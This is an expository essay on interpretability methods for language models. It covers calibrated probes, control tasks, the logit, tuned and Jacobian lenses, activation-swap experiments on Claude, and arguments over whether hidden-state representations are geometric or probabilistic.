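Suppose a probe for French outputs 0.9 for some hidden state. The number could be the probe's estimate of the probability that the text is French, or the probability the network itself assigns to that. It could also measure how much of the text is French, if a page with one French quotation scores lower than a page entirely in French.

The probe computes σ(β · h + b), so an output of 0.9 corresponds to a score of 2.2 inside the brackets. That score depends on choices unrelated to the network. A heavier penalty on large weights might halve both β and b, and the same hidden state would get a score of 1.1 and an output of 0.75. If there is no penalty and a flat boundary separates the training examples perfectly, the weights keep growing as training continues, and nearly every output approaches 0 or 1.

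Calibration on new labelled texts removes this arbitrariness, as it does for cosines. After that, 0.9 is a sound forecast for someone who knows only a text's probe score. As with cosines, the forecast may fail for other kinds of text, and Park and colleagues warn that it is not guaranteed to hold once steering has moved a hidden state away from the training data.

High accuracy may also come from the probe's own flexibility. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to check for this. For a probe that predicts parts of speech, researchers give every word a fixed random label, so that "cat" is always a 3 and "run" always a 7, and train the same kind of probe on those labels. The labels have no grammatical content, so the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. If accuracy is 97% on parts of speech and 93% on random labels, the first score is weak evidence of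 how the network represents grammar. Scores of 97% and 70% would be much more informative. Randomly reassigning the 36 belief targets in the Random–Random–XOR experiment would also be a control task.

A calibrated probe that passes a control task may still measure something other than the network's belief. Researchers can test this with cases where the possible interpretations of the probe's output predict different results. Suppose a network answers "Portuguese" when asked the language of a Spanish text. A probe that gives a high probability to Spanish is detecting evidence that the network didn't use in its answer, whereas a high probability for Portuguese means the probe is tracking the answer. To distinguish certainty from intensity, researchers can compare "It was a good film" with "It was the best film ever made." Both are clearly positive, so if a probe for positive reviews doubles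 its score from the first to the second, the score is tracking strength and not just certainty. The most direct check uses artificial sources for which the belief can be calculated, such as the two coins.

### Reading middle layers as predictions

A lens avoids human labels by turning a hidden state from a middle layer into a distribution over next tokens. The simplest is the logit lens, which a pseudonymous author, nostalgebraist, introduced in 2020. It starts from the fact that the last hidden state equals the one at layer ℓ plus the updates F from all later layers:

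h(last) = h(ℓ) + F(ℓ) + F(ℓ + 1) + …

The logit lens sets the later updates to zero and scores the result as if it were the last hidden state.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens works reasonably well for GPT-2 but not for several other models. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the lens's top token in more than half the layers was often the most recent input token. The lens was also biased, giving some tokens too much probability on average and others too little. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the average distributions of the final layer and the lens was around 4 to 5 bits, compared with 0.0068 bits between the average distributions of two Pythia models of very different sizes.

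Belrose and colleagues conclude that one can't read the lens's outputs from layer to layer as a belief that responds to evidence. An ideal observer's belief doesn't shift in a predictable direction. With the two coins, the belief in the first coin starts at 0.5, and the first toss moves it to 0.8 or 0.2 equally often, so its average stays at 0.5. The lens, however, underrates some tokens, and anyone who knew which ones could bet on them and make money on average. Passing the test for bias wouldn't show that a lens's outputs are such a belief, either. A lens that ignored the text and always gave each token its average probability would pass but reveal nothing about the hidden state.

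The tuned lens corrects for the different arrangement of each layer. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix A and adds a vector b, both specific to the layer, before applying the logit lens:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(A h + b)

Belrose and colleagues chose A and b to minimise the KL divergence from the model's final distribution to the lens's. Because the target is the model's own output, training does not reward the lens for learning facts that the model lacks. The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better. Removing the directions that mattered most to the lens also tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output, which is some evidence that the model uses those directions.

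The tuned lens forecasts the network's final prediction, and a good forecast can give the answer before the network has computed it. Suppose a hidden state represents "Mars" together with signs that the question is about colour. Such states usually lead to "red", so "red" is the best forecast even if the network has not computed it yet.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found this pattern in Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a question with the intermediate step "Mars" and the answer "red", the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the layers, while the logit lens gave "Mars" first. In roughly the first third of the layers, the learned matrix A was almost the identity, and the tuned lens's advantage came almost entirely from b, which is the same for every text.

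### Vectors defined by their effect on later words

Gurnee and colleagues built a different lens from the effects of small changes. For a given layer, they calculated how a slight change in the hidden state at position t alters the last hidden state at t and at every later position t′. They averaged the result over positions and 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h(last, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

Apart from normalisation, the score of token y is then

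u(y) · J h = v(y) · h, where v(y) = Jᵀ u(y)

The vector v(y) is the token's Jacobian lens vector, or J-lens vector. If later layers on average doubled the first coordinate of the toy model's hidden state and left the second alone, the J-lens vector for "dog" would be (1.6, 0.6) instead of (0.8, 0.6). The vector is defined only in terms of outputs, and measures how much a small push to the hidden state would raise the token's logit, now or later, in a typical text. A token can therefore score highly even if the model isn't about to produce it.

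Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains the difference from the tuned lens in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The tuned lens uses regression, which captures whatever usually follows from a hidden state, including results that later layers have yet to compute. An infinitesimal change to the hidden state is too small to trigger that later computation.

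Of the three lenses, the J-lens was the worst at matching the model's next-token distribution through most of the layers, but the best at finding intermediate words such as "Mars" in all six sets of test prompts. On two-step questions, removing its direction for the intermediate word also changed the output about twice as much as removing the other lenses' directions. The next-token distribution that best fits a middle hidden state is therefore a poor description of what the state contributes.

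To test whether Claude uses J-lens vectors, the researchers swapped the components along two of them. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers 8, and "spider" appears in the readout although it is in neither the question nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, swaps produced the answer that fit the new word 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

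The vector for "spider" may simply contain some of the vector for "8". Gurnee and colleagues answer that swapping the intermediate word took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, typically by about 17% of the network's depth. Nanda finds this persuasive and reports that his team reproduced the core results in Qwen 3.6 27B. He adds that the two swaps were about equally effective for some of the Qwen prompts, so the "spider" vector's overlap with the answer could still explain the results in those cases. *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports an unsuccessful attempt with a much smaller model.

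One experiment shows especially clearly that a concept can be decoded from a model without the model using it for the task. Claude read passages in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while it read the question. The readout contained "Spanish" about equally often in every task, but the swap affected only some tasks.

| Task | Normal response | Response after the exchange |
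|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language (one French sentence inserted) | Yes | Yes |

Results were similar across eight passages. The same vector component is decodable in all four tasks, but the last two hardly depend on it. A model can also use information that the readout doesn't show. Claude breaks lines at about the right width, so it must use the number of characters in a line, yet no numbers appeared in the readout as it did this. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked for the line length. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties then changed the answer from 46 to 65, but the same swap didn't move the line breaks.

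In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. In early layers, the hidden state's position between the two pure cases followed the proportions of the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the network, it stayed near one end or the other and switched abruptly at some proportion. A halfway position in an early layer therefore reflects a blend of inputs, not a 50% probability for each country. In later layers, the position shows which country the network has selected but doesn't measure how strong the evidence was.

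The researchers also split the vectors for whole concepts into a part that a few J-lens vectors can reproduce and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance. When Claude had to think of an item in a category and name it, swapping in this part from another item's vector put the new item among the five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. The 6% to 7% is a Euclidean measure, so it would change if we stretched the coordinates. The difference between the two swaps is better evidence that a small part of the vector largely determines which item Claude names in this task.

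The exchanges also depend on Euclidean geometry, because they add J-lens vectors, which are weights for scoring hidden states, to the hidden states themselves. Dual steering avoids this type mismatch. The exchanges often work anyway, which suggests that the directions for reading and changing a concept roughly agree in these models, though the definition of J-lens vectors doesn't guarantee it.

Nanda suggests that many circuits might share one direction per concept because this is efficient. A fact such as Michael Jordan's sport is useful for many later predictions, and a shared format lets every part of the network that uses the fact read it in the same way. He thinks the J-lens vectors are only a useful approximation of the true format. The lens works only for concepts that are single tokens, and some readouts make no sense to the researchers. Readouts from the first third of the network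 are mostly noise, either because there is nothing to find or because the average J is too crude there.

Anthropic's summary of the study, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), compares these representations with the small part of brain activity that people can consciously access. The results about vectors don't depend on that comparison, and Nanda declines to judge it.

### The case for studying shapes

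Engineers at Goodfire think the shapes themselves are the thing to understand. They compare the shapes to data structures in a program and argue that nobody could fully explain how a laptop sorts a list without knowing what bits are.

Their clearest example is a small network that receives an image of a car in a valley and an instruction to accelerate left or right, and predicts the next image. Although the car's position is a single quantity, the network doesn't represent it along a single direction. The embeddings of images with the car at different positions form a long, curved string, with neighbouring positions next to each other. Moving the hidden state along a curve fitted to the string made the car in the predicted image travel smoothly up and down the slope. Moving it in a straight line between two positions produced garbled images, and sometimes the line crossed another part of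 the string and the car jumped to the position represented there.

Sparse autoencoders provide a second example. They break hidden states down into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. Goodfire found a curved set of hidden states for words ordered by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". The autoencoder's directions for the same set had unrelated labels, such as words beginning with "Hor" and descriptions of triangles. The whole curve is much easier to interpret than this list. Unlike the car example, this one includes no intervention, so it is evidence that the rhyme order can be decoded from the hidden states, but not yet that the model uses it.

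### The argument from training

Someone could accept all these findings and still hold that the shapes matter only as a record of probabilities. The argument would be:

1. Training rewards a language model only for its output probabilities.
2. Anything that makes no difference to those probabilities is idle.
3. So the geometric relations that do any work are really probabilistic relations.

Park and colleagues come close to this with their geometry of output distributions, but they apply it only to vectors that enter a softmax and don't draw the third conclusion.

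The first premise is roughly right for next-token training, but the architecture and optimiser also influence which of many equally good sets of vectors training reaches. In the artificial language, for example, leaving out one scaling step preserved the grouping by colour and shape. A defender can reply that the argument is about what the vectors do, regardless of where they came from.

The second premise fails if the model may still learn. Suppose the toy model's hidden state is (2, 1) in one context, and (1, 0) and (0, 2) in a second and third. If a training step on the first context changes only the unembedding vector for "dog", it adds a multiple of (2, 1) to that vector. This raises the logit of "dog" equally in the other two contexts, because both hidden states have a dot product of 2 with (2, 1). Multiplying the first coordinate of every hidden state by 4 and dividing that of every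 unembedding vector by 4 leaves the probabilities before the step unchanged. But the dot products become 32 and 2, so the step raises the logit 16 times as much in the second context as in the third. Geometry that doesn't affect a model's current outputs can therefore determine what it learns next. The best reply is to restrict the argument to models whose weights no longer change, which are the ones most interpretability research studies.

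Middle layers raise another problem, because one hidden state serves many later computations. Gurnee and colleagues swapped "France" for "China" in questions about the country's capital, language and continent, and the same swap changed all three answers. A single next-token distribution can't describe all of these uses. A defender of the argument can widen "output probabilities" to include the probability of every possible continuation, as the full definition of a belief state does. This saves the premise but makes it as hard to apply as that definition. Even the J-lens, which averages over many futures, missed the line length that Claude was using. A middle hidden state also has no distribution of its own, since attention combines it with the hidden states at other positions before the output.

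The conclusion is too strong even if both premises hold. A relation between vectors can be determined by probabilities and still be geometric. Output distributions can themselves form a circle or a curve, just as the beliefs about Mess3 form a fractal in a triangle. A successful reduction would specify which points to measure and how, but those points would still have a shape to describe.

### The argument from directions

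The opposing argument starts from experiments:

1. Directions and curves among the hidden states decode concepts.
2. Moving a hidden state along them changes behaviour to match.
3. So the meaning of the vectors is geometric.

The first premise is weak without control tasks, because a flexible probe can decode almost anything. The second is stronger, but it holds only for particular uses. For example, the direction for "Spanish" controlled Claude's answers about the language, while something else kept its continuations in Spanish.

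The main objection is that both tests, probing and steering, are stated in probabilities. For a language model, a probe gives the probability of a concept given a hidden state, and steering succeeds if it changes the probabilities of the next tokens. The tests also can't confirm exact shapes. If a circle of months were stretched into an ellipse, it would pass both tests equally well with adjusted weights and rotations.

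A defender of geometry can answer that the evidence for a claim is different from what the claim is about. A mercury thermometer shows temperature by the length of its column, but temperature is not a length. The car network also predicts an image rather than a distribution over outcomes. If its training minimises squared error, we can rewrite that error as a log-probability under a Gaussian with a fixed spread, but this doesn't help us understand how the network represents the car. For such networks, the objection can only be that the tests refer to outputs, which is true of any experiment on what a network does.

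The better reply is that a shape supports predictions about cases nobody has tried. Someone who has fitted a curve to a few positions of the car can predict which image a point between them will produce. A list of observed outputs gives no such prediction without a rule for extending it, which the curve supplies. But a stretched curve would predict the same results, so successful predictions support only the order of the points and which ones are neighbours, not their exact distances and angles.
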